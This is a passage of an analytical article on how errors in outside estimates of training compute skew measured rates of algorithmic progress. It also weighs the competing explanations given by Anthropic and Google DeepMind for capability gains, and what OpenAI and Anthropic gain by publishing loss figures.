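When outsiders overestimate a new model's compute, they underestimate how much its developer's methods have improved. Suppose that matching a company's newest model with the methods of two years ago would have taken 1,000 times as much compute as the company's best model from that time. If outsiders believe the new model took 100 times as much, they attribute the remaining factor of ten to two years of algorithmic progress, or 3.2-fold a year.

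If they have overestimated the new model's compute tenfold, it took only 10 times as much as the old one. Better methods then account for a factor of 100, or 10-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the improvement that comes from methods rises from one third to two thirds, so the same data would now suggest that the industry is driven mainly by algorithms rather than compute.

A tenfold error at the end of a one-year period multiplies the estimated yearly rate by 10, compared with 3.2 for a two-year period and 1.8 for a four-year period. If outsiders had overestimated the training compute of both models tenfold, the errors would cancel. If they had overestimated only the old model's compute, they would have exaggerated algorithmic progress instead.

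Anthropic didn't say how large the overestimates were. A fourfold error, the size of Nesov's revision, would double the yearly rate over a two-year comparison. Published rates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to 60-fold a year, so a correction of this size matters but wouldn't be enough by itself to show which is right.

### Algorithms or compute

Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. The loss figures offer some support for this. Opus 5.5 is smaller than the Fable models, yet its loss was lower than that of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. This suggests better methods or data, though Anthropic may also have trained Opus 5.5 on more tokens. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods equivalent to about three times as much compute, while Fable 5.2 may only be a longer-trained version of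 Fable 5.

Google DeepMind explained its own progress differently in October 2026. It credited more compute and organisational investment when its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend.

Both accounts can be true, because Kaplan was explaining several years of growth in capability and DeepMind was explaining why one model did better than its trend. If improved methods produced a steady upward trend, a company could still rise above it by spending more on one model. The companies may also differ, since Google owns more AI chips than anyone else and can increase its compute more easily than Anthropic, which was paying high short-term prices for extra capacity in 2026.

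Organisational investment is hard to place on either side, because more staff and better coordination may produce better methods. Kaplan's category has a similar problem, because finding the better methods took a lot of compute for experiments. This is one reason he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

The most useful chart would be the one Raschka asked for, which plots OpenAI's loss against training compute instead of time. With both numbers for each model, outsiders could see how much loss had fallen at the same compute. OpenAI and Anthropic both published losses, but OpenAI gave no compute figures, and Anthropic gave only an upper limit on compute for most of its recent models, without saying which ones.

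### What each company gains by publishing

For much of 2025, OpenAI had faced claims that pretraining had stalled. It answered them with its loss curve, which ended with an internal model and so showed investors and recruits that more progress was coming. Proposing a measure first also gives a company some influence over the eventual rules. The disadvantage was that competitors learned roughly how good OpenAI's pretraining is and how fast it is improving, though little about how to copy it.

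Anthropic was under some pressure to reply. On 30 November thezvi called on it to publish its own losses, quoting the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI and added "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic evidently considered a list of losses less useful to competitors than the evidence it had removed from METR's public assessment a month earlier. That is plausible, because a loss shows how well a training method worked without describing the method.

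The compute statement also makes Anthropic look good. OpenAI had told investors that its larger compute supply was an advantage, and Anthropic was selling shares while paying heavily for extra chips. A claim that Anthropic reaches the frontier with modest training runs is good news for its investors. McCandlish acknowledged that releasing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, according to IT之家, and he used it to argue for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. Both points suggest he was sincere, but they don't verify the figures.

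DeepMind's explanation and Kaplan's are about equally convenient for their own companies. Google, the company with the most chips, credited compute, while Anthropic, which had to rent chips at high prices, credited its methods. Neither published the compute totals that others would need to check these explanations.
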